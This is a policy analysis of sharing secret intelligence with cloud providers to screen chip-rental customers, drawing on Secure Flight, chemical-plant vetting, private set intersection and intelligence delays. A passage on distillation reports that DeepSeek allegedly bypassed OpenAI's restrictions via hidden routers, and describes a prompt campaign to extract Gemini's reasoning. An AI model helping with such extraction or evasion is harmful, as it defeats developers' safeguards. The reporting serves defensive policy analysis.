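Rules like these could also use very vague intelligence about chips. Suppose an agency knows only that the barred firm wants 10,000 chips before spring and tends to use month-old companies that pay through two particular banks. The agency could hardly put that in a tearline. A government matching system could flag every order that fits, including orders from front companies that no agency has yet identified. It would also flag honest start-ups that use the same banks. Three Homeland Security offices review TSA's rules every quarter, partly to check that they are no broader than the threat requires.

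### What it got wrong and what it cost

Secure Flight wrongly stops very few people. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2013 the computer flagged between 0.07 and 0.09 percent of domestic passengers as possible matches. After analysts reviewed the matches, between 0.0017 and 0.0026 percent of passengers arrived at the airport still wrongly matched to someone on the no-fly or selectee list. Grover (2014) states in *Secure Flight*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, that the system checked about 2 million passengers a day, so these rates imply some 34 to 52 misidentified passengers daily. That figure excludes people whom TSA confused with entries on its newer lists.

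Accuracy depends on misses as well as false alarms, since a system that never flagged anyone would raise no false alarms. TSA had no regular measure of how many listed people Secure Flight missed. When GAO asked for a list of the known misses, TSA took more than six months to compile one, and it was incomplete. TSA did have ways of estimating the number. Before the launch, it had run invented passengers against an invented watchlist, and it sometimes matched old passenger records again to see whom the system would miss if its settings changed. After GAO's report, DHS said TSA would explore using test data to measure how well the matching worked.

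Programme officials told GAO (2010) that Secure Flight had received $358 million since the 2004 fiscal year, and TSA estimated that it would cost $1.36 billion through 2020. Operating it cost about $93 million in 2014, or roughly 13 cents per passenger. A system for chip rentals would be far smaller. Even if every provider submitted every order above a few hundred chips, the agency might receive thousands of requests a year, and analysts could review many of them individually.

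The comparison is less favourable on identity. A passenger has one birth date and usually one passport, which an officer at the airport compares with the passenger's face. Even so, some people get through with forged documents, and TSA can't know how many. The trading company doesn't need forgeries because it is a real company with genuine papers, and the barred firm can register another within days. Matching on names alone would catch only the firm's careless fronts. To catch the others, the agency would need details that are harder to replace, such as bank accounts and the people who sign for them.

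Moving the matching from companies to the government protects the list only if the companies stop holding copies. In January 2023 the Daily Dot reported that a hacker had found a 2019 version of the no-fly list on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a US regional airline. By then TSA, rather than the airlines, had been checking passengers against the list for more than 12 years.

### Vetting workers at chemical plants

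A smaller and cheaper scheme checked people who worked with dangerous chemicals. Federal rules dating from 2007 required about 3,200 plants that the government considered high-risk to find out whether staff and unescorted visitors had terrorist ties. The plants had no access to the terrorist watchlist, so DHS began checking names for the riskiest ones in December 2015 and extended the service to all the high-risk plants in 2019.

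GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes how the programme vetted workers at chemical plants. A plant could send a worker's name and birth date to CISA, which kept checking them against the watchlist until the plant removed the worker from the system. The plant could also rely on earlier vetting by another government programme, or inspect the worker's government-issued card. DHS says it vetted about 500,000 people in all and found 13 on the watchlist. The programme cost about $500,000 a year.

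That is about one match for every 38,000 people, at roughly $300,000 per match. Whether this was good value depends on what the 13 people matched would have done, and the watchlist includes suspects, some of whom may have been harmless. The low running cost is more relevant to cloud screening. It was low because the government had already built the watchlist and the systems for searching it. An agency that wanted to check chip customers would have to build its list first.

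Congress let the legal authority for the rules lapse on 28 July 2023, and the vetting stopped. Six months later, Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reported CISA's estimate that 54,000 people who had gained or were seeking access to the chemicals had not been vetted. A CISA official thought the programme would probably have found at least one suspected terrorist in that time, which fits the rate at which it had found them before. CISA officials, industry representatives and all six companies GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting the biggest security problem since the lapse.

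GAO recommended that CISA look for a way to offer voluntary vetting and ask Congress for authority if necessary. DHS rejected the recommendation, saying that collecting sensitive personal information without the old legal framework would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, including how to treat people who dispute a result. CISA officials also told GAO that they couldn't predict how many plants would join. GAO replied that CISA could limit the program's size.

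A voluntary scheme for cloud customers would face the same objections, possibly from the same department. The Stored Communications Act also limits which customer records providers can voluntarily give the government. Airlines didn't have this problem because a rule required them to hand over passenger data. A government-held list for chip rentals would therefore probably need an act of Congress, and if that act had an expiry date, the screening could lapse as the chemical programme did.

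The plants' option of inspecting a card may miss people whose approval has been withdrawn. About 2 million people hold the card, which admits workers to US ports without an escort, and GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) found a risk that people whose cards the government had revoked could still get in. Certificates for approved cloud customers could have a similar problem, because a barred firm could buy a small company that already had one. Checking with the agency again before each large order would be safer.

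### Secret signatures inside a company's equipment

The government can also put the secret list inside equipment at an approved company, a middle option between sending the list to cloud providers and having them send customer names to the government. DHS built two systems of this kind to block cyberattacks. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which it began deploying in 2013, protected federal civilian agencies. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services provided similar protection to private companies and to state and local governments that bought it.

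Both used classified signatures, which are patterns that identify an attack, such as the domain name of a hostile server or the features of a malicious email. DHS gave them to a few large internet companies with facility clearances, cleared staff and secured equipment, including AT&T and CenturyLink. A protected organisation sent its traffic through that equipment, which redirected lookups of hostile domains to a harmless server and held back malicious emails. The organisation got the protection without seeing the list, and in the commercial service the government did not see the organisation's traffic.

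CISA has since moved federal agencies towards newer tools. In 2022 it introduced Protective DNS, which replaced EINSTEIN for blocking hostile domains. It is unclear whether companies can still buy Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. An earlier pilot with defence contractors also raised doubts about how much the secret signatures added to what companies already knew.

For chip rentals, the approved company might be one that already sells sanctions-screening software to cloud providers. An agency would load the barred firm's accounts, directors and front companies into a secured machine at that company. A neocloud would submit the trading company's details, and the machine would return "clear" or "hold". Private companies would keep the customer records, which should ease the problem with the Stored Communications Act and might reassure foreign customers who don't want Washington to know what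 they rent.

The agency would still have to trust the approved company, whose engineers would maintain a machine that holds secret names. But it would need to clear staff at only one or two specialist firms instead of at every provider. That is a real gain, though an agency that refuses to let the account number leave the building would not accept this arrangement.

### Why scrambling the names is not enough

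Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, is meant to remove the remaining need for trust. The agency keeps its list, the provider keeps its customer records, and the two learn only which entries they have in common.

The obvious shortcut is hashing. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string, always the same one for the same text, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The agency could hash its list of front companies and send the results to providers, who would hash their customers' names and look for matches.

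Giving the provider hashed names fails to keep the list secret because the provider can guess the names. Company names are in public registers, and a laptop can hash millions of them a second. A curious employee could hash every name in a register of five million companies, compare the results with the agency's hashes and identify the listed companies within seconds. Adding a secret word to each name before hashing would not help, because the provider would need the same word to hash its own customers' names.

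Private set intersection fixes this by giving each side a secret number. This toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The agency's secret number is 3 and the provider's is 5. The provider has two customers, the trading company and an honest bakery, and an agreed public rule turns their names into 4 and 9. Only the trading company is on the agency's list.

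1. The provider raises each customer's number to the power of 5. For the trading company, 4⁵ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. For the bakery, 9⁵ is 59,049, which leaves 8. It sends 12 and 8 to the agency.
2. The agency raises those to the power of 3. It turns 12 into 1,728, which leaves 3, and 8 into 512, which leaves 6. It sends back 3 and 6 in the same order.
3. The agency raises its own entry, 4, to the power of 3. This gives 64, which leaves 18, and it sends 18 to the provider.
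4. The provider raises 18 to the power of 5. This gives 1,889,568, which leaves 3.

The provider now sees that the agency's entry and the trading company, the provider's first customer, both ended up as 3, so the trading company is on the list. The bakery ended up as 6, which doesn't match the agency's entry. If the bakery had been on the list, the agency would have sent 16 in the third step, and the provider would have turned that into 6 as well.

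The order makes no difference because the starting number ends up raised to the power of 15 either way. With these secret numbers, different starting numbers always give different results, so the method produces no false matches as long as different names have been turned into different numbers.

Guessing no longer works as it did with hashes. To test whether the 18 it received stands for some company in a register, the provider would need the agency's secret number, 3. In the toy version, it could find that number by trying every possible power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on curves, and no publicly known method recovers the secret number in a practical time. Google has used a version of the technique since 2019 to check people's passwords against billions of leaked ones without learning the passwords.

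An agency would still have reason to hesitate. The provider could keep the scrambled list, and a better computer or a mathematical advance might let someone unscramble it in 15 years, when the accountant could still be living near the firm. A dishonest provider could also add invented customers to its records to test whether particular names are on the list.

### What sealed matching leaves unsolved

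The method recognises only exact matches. If the agency's list has the trading company as "Ltd" and the provider's records have "Limited", the public rule will probably turn the two names into unrelated numbers. The two sides can agree to strip out such endings, spaces and punctuation, and the agency can enter several spellings of each name. Airlines did something similar before Secure Flight, with the same risk of missing a variation that nobody thought of. Researchers have designed versions that tolerate small differences, but they need much more computation.

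Secure Flight shows near matches to an analyst, who checks the rest of the file. Sealed matching prevents this because it is designed to stop anyone from seeing entries that don't match. It works much better with account numbers and company registration numbers than with names, since a bank will reject a payment if the sender's account number is mistyped.

A front company registered last week will not match the secret list unless it shares an account or a director with a company the agency knows about. Sealed matching is less able to catch such companies than direct submission, because the agency never sees the customer data and so can't run rules over it. The provider might check all its customers, find no matches and feel more confident than it should.

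The two sides must also decide who learns of a match. In the toy version, the provider does, because it makes the final comparison. If the provider sent its last result to the agency instead, the agency would learn that a front company on its list was a customer, and the provider would learn nothing.

An agency with an informant to protect would prefer to keep the list itself. It could consider the informant's safety before deciding whether to tell anyone about a match, or let a barred firm carry on for a while in order to watch it. DHS reserved a similar choice in its chemical programme. In 2015 it said it would not routinely tell a plant that a worker had matched, but would contact the plant where appropriate, subject to the needs of police and intelligence agencies. However, a cloud provider that learns of a match only when an agency chooses to tell it may serve a barred firm for weeks,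 and might reasonably ask why it is taking part.

### An answer without reasons

However the matching works, the provider gets an answer it can't examine. This is hardly a problem for an airline, because an agent who sees "passenger inhibited" withholds the boarding pass, and TSA officers do the extra search when the answer is "selectee". But a cloud provider has to do the extra checks itself, and a screener who receives "check further" doesn't know whether to ask about the trading company's owners, its bank account or its plans for the chips.

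She also can't tell whether the agency has made a mistake, such as confusing her customer with another company of the same name. If she has already spoken to the customer's engineers and seen its contracts, she knows things that the agency doesn't, but a one-word answer gives her nothing to compare them with. She also can't use the intelligence to screen other customers, as the cleared employee could when she recognised a lawyer's name in the full report.

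An answer of "clear" may do more harm than "hold". It means only that the agency found no matching entry, but a salesperson with idle chips could treat it as official approval and stop asking why a two-month-old trading company needs 2,000 of them. Providers would also want the answer to protect them under the November export rule if the customer later turned out to be a front. If the government agreed, a barred firm that got one new company past the check would have a front that no provider had reason to question. Calling the answer "no match" and requiring providers to do their usual checks anyway would reduce this risk, but it would also give them less reason to take part.

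One advantage of getting no reasons is that the provider doesn't have to decide whether a stranger's claim about two shareholders is true. If the law required the provider to obey a "hold", an angry customer would have to argue with the government. For an order that the agency is sure about, that may be all the provider wants.

The agency could add a code to its answer, telling the screener to look at ownership, payment, location or use. This would give her somewhere to start, and would do little harm if the worry were about location. But for the trading company the useful code is "payment", and if the screener began asking about the bank account, she would alert the finance department that the agency was trying to conceal.

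## Does secret intelligence tell providers anything new?

Clearances, tearlines, partnerships and government-held lists all cost money and put sources at some risk. They have little value if the provider already knows what the agency would tell it, and people disagree about how often that happens.

### Who sees more

Supporters of sharing think agencies know things that companies cannot find out. In August 2011 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the government had a "special sauce" of malicious code signatures, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The argument looks even stronger for intelligence about a customer's ownership, intent and military ties. A provider could not tell from its logs that a barred firm is paying two people to pose as the trading company's owners.

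Large providers say they see more of the relevant traffic than any agency does. In 2023 Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said his company had a larger network footprint than any other cloud provider and had often supplied the pivotal part of a CISA advisory, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. Google also finds state-backed users without publicly crediting an agency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google disabled accounts and other assets of Chinese and Iranian government hackers who had used its Gemini model to research their targets.

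Google shut down a group it calls UNC6418 without knowing who was behind it. The group's behavior was reason enough, because it had used Gemini to look up people's email addresses and account details, then sent those people phishing emails. The trading company does nothing so obviously hostile. So a provider's wide view of traffic is good evidence that it can catch hackers, but much weaker evidence that it can catch front companies.

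### The 2011 pilot

The closest thing to a direct test is a Pentagon pilot that began in May 2011. The NSA gave classified signatures to internet carriers, which used them to protect 17 companies, mostly large defence contractors.

About halfway through the pilot, Lynn said it had revealed hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011).

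Carnegie Mellon University's later evaluation of the pilot for the Pentagon was less favourable. Of 52 cases of malicious activity that the pilot detected, only two, or about 4 percent, came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. The Pentagon gave the study to Congress without publishing it, so these figures come from ExecutiveGov's summary of a January 2012 Washington Post report. *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, the Benton Institute's summary of the same report, omits the figures but says that in many cases the signatures stopped only what the companies could have blocked themselves.

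Lynn's figure of hundreds and the evaluators' figure of two do not necessarily conflict. One attack can involve many emails, and each might count as an attempted intrusion. A signature can also be new to a company and never match anything, so the number of new signatures is a poor measure of how many attacks they catch.

The 4 percent figure is limited evidence, partly because it comes from only 52 cases. If those were typical of attacks in general, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. The evaluators also found that the first signatures were "stale when deployed". Old signatures have had more time to reach companies by other routes, so fresher ones might have done better. The figure also doesn't measure how much damage the two attacks would have done. Eric Rosenbach, a Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, defended the pilot as "one additional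 tool" in Raw Story's *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012). His defense is reasonable if either attack would have exposed a contractor's plans for a weapon.

The choice of companies probably matters most. The participants included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which had strong security teams. Lockheed had detected and stopped a serious attack on its network that same spring. The evaluators thought the signatures would help companies with weaker defences more, and there are many of those. Small businesses now make up 80 percent of defence contractors, and many have outsourced their IT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program*. By the same reasoning, a neocloud with two compliance staff should learn more from secret intelligence than Amazon would.

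### Why ownership may be different

Network signatures are a poor guide to the value of ownership intelligence, because the same attack can reach many targets. Hackers who send the same malicious file to a weapons maker, a bank and a university give a sample to all three and to the security companies that work for them. Even if the NSA finds the file first, others will find it too. But only a handful of people know who secretly owns a trading company, and they have good reason to keep quiet. If an agency learns who the owner is, a cloud provider is much less likely to know already than it would be with a malicious file.

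But the agency is also less likely to learn about a front company than about attack signatures. An agency that watches a group of hackers can collect signatures from all their attacks, whereas it may need a source in or near a particular firm to find out that the firm is a front.

Some of what agencies classify is also available elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal traced the Indonesian chips without a security clearance. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes DeepSeek's role in streamlining the Chinese military's healthcare system. A secret report might add details, but a screener wouldn't need it to find out whether DeepSeek had military ties. Secret intelligence is more likely to tell providers something new when it concerns an obscure company than a famous one.

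### What AI companies found for themselves

Distillation offers a more recent comparison, because AI developers and the government have both published what they know about it. The developers raised the issue first. OpenAI began voicing concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent the House committee on China a memo alleging that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically, and had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions by using third-party routers that hid the source of their requests, Just Security reports.

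Google published its own findings the same day. It described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and said its systems had recognised the attack in real time. It did not name any company, and attributed such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world.

Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model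 capabilities* dates the letter to 10 June, five days after the campaign ended.

In its February disclosure, Anthropic explained how it worked out who was behind the accounts. It compared internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests, and traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It matched the data on Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic credited no intelligence agency with any of this. Agencies are supposed to be good at finding the real customer behind a false name, but Anthropic says it did this from its own records and public sources.

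The government's April memo named no companies, and Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations that year. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, but Anthropic had already accused four of them. Anthropic had also already reported some of the behaviour the advisory described. In February, it said that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

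The two new names were StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory also seems to add some detail about the Chinese companies' internal operations. According to SecureWorld, StepFun ran its access through pools of employee accounts, and the companies built central systems that removed identifying data and chose the cheapest route to each model. A US developer sees only the requests that reach it, so it would struggle to discover this alone. The agencies may have learned it from secret sources, although several developers could have worked out some of it by comparing their logs.

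The agencies also answered a question that the companies could not, which was how central distillation is to Chinese developers' work. In the spring, Just Security had pointed out that the public record did not show this for any one developer. In their advisory, the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese developers' work, but the reason they gave was the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which the US developers had already described.

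This record supports the sceptics, but less strongly than it first appears. A public advisory leaves out whatever the agencies thought too sensitive to print, and they may have told the developers more in private. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with "relevant authorities", so the agencies may also have been repeating what it told them. The accusations are one-sided, because they come from companies with a commercial interest in restraining their Chinese competitors.

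The comparison especially favours the companies because a developer can read every prompt a distiller sends. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly from huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. If Moonshot rented chips through the trading company, the cloud provider might have no prompts to examine and no researchers' details to match.

### Customers who can beat the checks

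Critics of customer screening make a different argument, that the most dangerous customers will get through whatever the provider does. In 2023 the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of technology and telecoms executives, unanimously approved a report against making cloud providers verify their customers. Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, wrote the report and argued that the hackers who worry the government most, including those who work for states, would easily evade the checks.

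The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, explained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that malicious customers could get past screening by paying with stolen cards, using a false identity, hiding behind a chain of shell companies, or buying an account that a provider had already verified. ITIF also doubted that the rule would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts to stay inside some American networks for at least five years.

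Amazon and the other providers on the committee had a financial interest in the question, since they would have had to pay for the checks. A senior official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Mark Montgomery, who had run a congressional commission on cyber policy, called the report disappointing. Still, the executives' main point is hard to dismiss, because the trading company would pass most of the checks in Egan and Heim's scheme.

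The best reply to sceptics of screening is that intelligence is meant to find the customers that providers' own checks miss. Good paperwork can fool a screener, but an intelligence agency might learn the truth from an accountant who helped to arrange it. If state-backed buyers can beat every check a provider makes, intelligence may be the only way to find them, which is a reason to share it. The sceptics come close to agreeing. NSTAC's report recommended that CISA and the NSA set up a working group with companies to address foreign abuse of American infrastructure. ITIF wanted the government to remove legal barriers to sharing, and said that companies and the government should each share information about cyber threats with the other.

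However, an adversary skilled enough to fool a provider may also be skilled enough to fool an agency. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden from both its victims and the government for years. A list of front companies would also miss an honest company whose account had been taken over by a state's agents. Taking over an account is less practical for a large chip rental, because the owner would notice a bill for 2,000 chips. Buying the company would avoid that problem, but it would involve more people who could talk. Secret intelligence is therefore most useful against a buyer who is careful enough to satisfy a screener but has confided in someone untrustworthy. The barred firm is one such buyer, and nobody has published an estimate of how many others there are.

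### Counting the overlap

Whether a secret list helps depends on how many of its names the provider would have picked out anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 large customers, of which 20 are front companies. Its own checks flag 12 of the fronts and about 200 honest customers, so only about 6 percent of the flags are right.

An agency's secret list names eight of the 20 fronts. It also wrongly matches five honest customers, perhaps because their names resemble those of real fronts. Eight of the 13 matches (62 percent) are correct, making the list about ten times as reliable as the provider's checks. But if the provider had already flagged five of the eight fronts, the list adds only three. It probably also adds all five honest customers, since the provider's checks flag only 2 percent of honest customers. Fronts would then make up three of the eight matches that are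 new to the provider, or about 38 percent.

An overlap of five out of eight is roughly what chance would produce. The provider catches 12 of the 20 fronts, or 60 percent, so if the agency were equally likely to find a front whether or not it looked suspicious, the provider would already have flagged 4.8 of the eight on average. The actual overlap could be higher, since a careless front might be easier for both the provider and the agency to find, or lower, if the agency concentrated on the best-hidden fronts. In the 2011 pilot, 50 of the 52 detections relied on data the companies already had. At that rate of overlap, the list would add about a third of one front.

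The same list is more useful to a weaker provider. If a neocloud's checks catch only four of the 20 fronts, it would by chance already have flagged one or two of the eight on the list, so the list would add six or seven.

All of this assumes that a provider learns the truth about every customer it flags, but real screening teams don't have time to investigate them all. Suppose this provider can properly investigate only 50 customers, and that a proper investigation always exposes a front. If it picks 50 of its 212 flagged customers at random, it will find about three fronts. With the secret list, it can start with the 13 names on it and find eight, then use the other 37 investigations on customers it flagged itself and find about one more.

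| Fronts on the list that the provider had already flagged | Fronts found if it investigates everyone flagged | Fronts found if it can investigate only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No secret list | 12 | about 3 |
| 0 of 8 | 20 | about 10 |
| 5 of 8 | 15 | about 9 |
| 8 of 8 | 12 | about 9 |

If the provider can investigate all 212 customers it has flagged, the list helps only by naming customers it hasn't flagged. If it can investigate only 50, overlap between the list and its own flags hardly matters. Even a list made up entirely of customers it had already flagged triples the number of fronts it finds, because the provider can use the list to choose which of the 212 to investigate.

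The pilot's evaluators were right to care about overlap, because a carrier's equipment blocks every email that matches a signature, and a second copy of the same signature adds nothing. But a report that only confirms a screener's suspicion can still help her, even though a count like the pilot's would record it as nothing new. She already has doubts about the trading company, but she has similar doubts about 200 honest customers, and the report could lead her to refuse the company's order.

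An agency and a provider could measure how much their lists overlap before they set up anything permanent. Some versions of sealed matching reveal only how many entries two lists have in common. The agency could compare its list once with all the provider's customers and once with those the provider had already flagged. The difference between the two counts is the number of customers on the agency's list that the provider had not flagged, and neither side would have to show the other a name. The provider would still have to investigate those customers to learn how many were honest.

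## Can the intelligence arrive before the customer is served?

Intelligence that is entirely new to a provider can still be useless if it arrives after the barred firm has finished using the provider's chips. Whether it arrives in time depends on how long the government takes to produce and share it, and on how quickly the customer can get the computing it wants.

### The agency's clock and the provider's

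On the government's side, a source has to report something, analysts have to check it and write it up, and whoever owns the source has to approve sharing it. Somebody then delivers the report to the provider, which compares it with its customer records and decides what to do.

How long a provider has to screen a customer depends on the order. A customer with a credit card can open a small account in minutes. A contract for thousands of chips usually takes days or weeks to negotiate, and the training run that follows takes weeks or months. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. The trading company has ordered 4.3 million chip-hours, so with similar chips it could finish a run of that size early in the ninth week of its 13-week rental.

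In an invented timetable, the barred firm tells its accountant on day 0 to set money aside for the rental. The accountant can't safely meet his CIA contact for ten days. Analysts then spend a week on his report, delivery and matching take a day, and the screener and her manager take three days to decide. These steps take 21 days, not counting the time the CIA needs to approve the warning. Meanwhile, the trading company negotiates its contract and starts using the chips on day 35, so the decision comes in time only if approval takes less than 14 days.

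| Time the CIA takes to approve | When the provider decides | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 24, before service starts | Refuse the order |
| 3 weeks | Day 42, one week into the rental | Stop the remaining 12 weeks |
| 60 days | Day 81, halfway through the rental | Stop the second half |
| 5 months | Day 171, six weeks after the rental ended | Refuse the next order and look for related accounts |

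Cutting the company off on day 81 would achieve less than the table suggests. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the company might already have downloaded one that was four-fifths trained, and it could finish training it elsewhere.

The provider can also delay the start of service. If the screener spends an extra two weeks asking for accounts and contracts, service starts on day 49, and a warning that took the CIA three weeks to approve arrives a week before that. Honest customers would have to wait too, and some would go to a competitor.

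### Clearances take months, but only once

A cleared screener doesn't have to wait for a tearline, but she needs her clearance before the report arrives. In the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, defence contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one. The Top Secret average consists of 20 days for the paperwork, 97 for the background investigation and 126 for the decision on whether to grant the clearance. At that pace, an employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance in early December 2026 would have it in early August 2027.

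In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave shorter times of 227 and 156 days, but only for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The newer figures cover all cases, so the two sets don't show how much the wait has changed. Across the government, even the fastest 90 percent take about twice as long as the targets of 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 for moderate-risk ones, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the vetting of government workers and contractors.

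Older figures deserve less trust. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 191 of 305 statistics (63 percent) from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on speed, 36 were inaccurate. The main cause was that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which should have averaged all but the slowest tenth of cases, also dropped the slowest tenth of times within each phase. This made the process look faster than it was. For one agency, the average time for the opening paperwork was reported as 28 days instead of 36. The security agency told GAO that it had corrected the method from the 2025 fiscal year, so this mistake should not affect the 2026 figures.

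A company without a facility clearance must also wait to get one, and that wait is hard to predict. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, reports that the security agency returns 67 percent of application packages as incomplete and publishes no processing time. Access to the most sensitive compartments can add delay. At a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, an industry representative complained that efforts to fix the nomination process for such access had made no progress in over a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

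These delays make clearances useless to a company that applies only after learning of a threat. But a provider has to wait only once for each employee, and later reports can reach that employee within days. The biggest providers can avoid most of the wait by choosing someone who already has a clearance. The Department of War takes about two days to accept a person whom another part of the department has already vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplemental metrics. CISA counted 1,991 active clearances among its private-sector partners in 2024, though it granted them for cyber defence and few are likely to belong to customer screeners.

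The FBI can move faster in an emergency. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, notes that the bureau sometimes grants company staff short-term access after an abbreviated background check. This resembles the one-day clearances the bureau gave bank executives in 2013.

### A fast feed can deliver old news

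Delivery is now the quickest step for unclassified indicators. CISA's automated feed shares whatever it receives, in real time. The DHS inspector general sampled 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 for *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) and judged that CISA had shared all of them promptly. The number of indicators recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, although one company supplied 89 percent of those in the public collection.

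An indicator can already be old when it enters the feed. The Treasury's security operations centre told inspectors that information from CISA had reached it several weeks or months after the adversaries were active. Commerce Department officials said that many indicators in the feed lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. Defence officials said that other agencies sometimes took weeks to supply enough detail to act on. These are federal agencies with cleared staff, so a neocloud would probably get the information even later.

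IC OIG nevertheless concluded that agencies had generally shared information on time. The inspectors counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible". By that standard, a warning that took the CIA three months to approve could count as timely if the CIA needed that long. The inspectors did not measure whether the warning came before the customer got the chips, which is what a screener needs to know.

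Recipients outside the federal government have complained more directly. One told auditors for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified. MSSP Alert's *GAO Warns Information Sharing Needed to Defend Critical Infrastructure from Cyber Attackers* reports that, of the 21 federal and outside organisations in that review, ten named a lack of timely sharing as a problem and 13 named limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. One case doesn't show that five-month delays are typical, but a delay that long would give the trading company time to complete its rental.

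In principle, an agency can avoid waiting for a public version by loading secret indicators into secured equipment, as CISA did with Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few infrastructure companies this way. It closed the service that December, having decided that classified indicators required more technology and staff time than their successes justified.

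How much a delay matters depends on what the indicator identifies. Verizon's 2015 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 75 percent of the attacks in one data set spread from the first victim to the second within a day, and more than 40 percent within an hour. An internet address from such an attack may be useless by the time an agency approves its release. The signatures in the Pentagon's 2011 pilot had the same problem.

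The trading company's bank account number would probably stay useful for months, so ownership intelligence probably goes out of date more slowly than the findings about stale cyber indicators suggest.

### How late was the September advisory?

The advisory on distillation, which the agencies published on 8 September 2026, gives approximate dates for each company's activity. These dates offer a rare chance to measure the delay between the activity and publication.

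| Company | Activity the agencies describe | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | More than 20 months from the start |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | More than a year from the start |
| Alibaba and MiniMax | Late 2025 | Less than a year |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Less than a year from the start |
| Z.AI | Billions of fragments of text taken by mid-2026 | A few months from the latest activity |

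DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, so any developer that first learned of the campaign from this advisory would have done so more than a year later. That delay is many times longer than a rental of 2,000 chips would have lasted.

These gaps run from the date an activity began, not the date the government learned of it, so they don't measure how slowly the government shared what it knew. An agency that discovered DeepSeek's campaign in August 2026 and published in September would have moved quickly. NSA, CISA and FBI did not say when they found out about any of the six companies.

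Public events allow a firmer estimate for three of the companies. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February, so officials could have known of the allegations by that day. The advisory came 197 days later, and 138 days after the White House memo about distillation, which named no companies. Some of that time presumably went into checking the claims, and the agencies may have warned developers privately. Still, a screener at a small neocloud who relied on official publications would have waited more than six months for the government to confirm Anthropic's public allegations.

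Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba only five days after that campaign ended. It had the evidence in its own logs and didn't need an intelligence agency's permission to describe it. A phone call to one provider could also be much quicker than a public advisory from three agencies, which all have to agree on the wording.

### Fewer people to move things along

Somebody has to press for approval and make that phone call, and the government has fewer people to do it than in early 2025. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people during 2025, about a third of its workforce, and JCDC lost most of its contractors. CISA's feed can run with few staff, but an employee has to notice that an intelligence report matters to a cloud provider, find out who owns the source and argue for a version the provider can read.

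The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC) was set up in 2015 under the Director of National Intelligence to combine different agencies' reporting on cyber threats and to get threat information downgraded to the lowest possible classification so that more people could use it. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would close it as a separate centre and move its core work elsewhere in her office, saying that it duplicated what other agencies did. It is unclear how much of the downgrading work continued.

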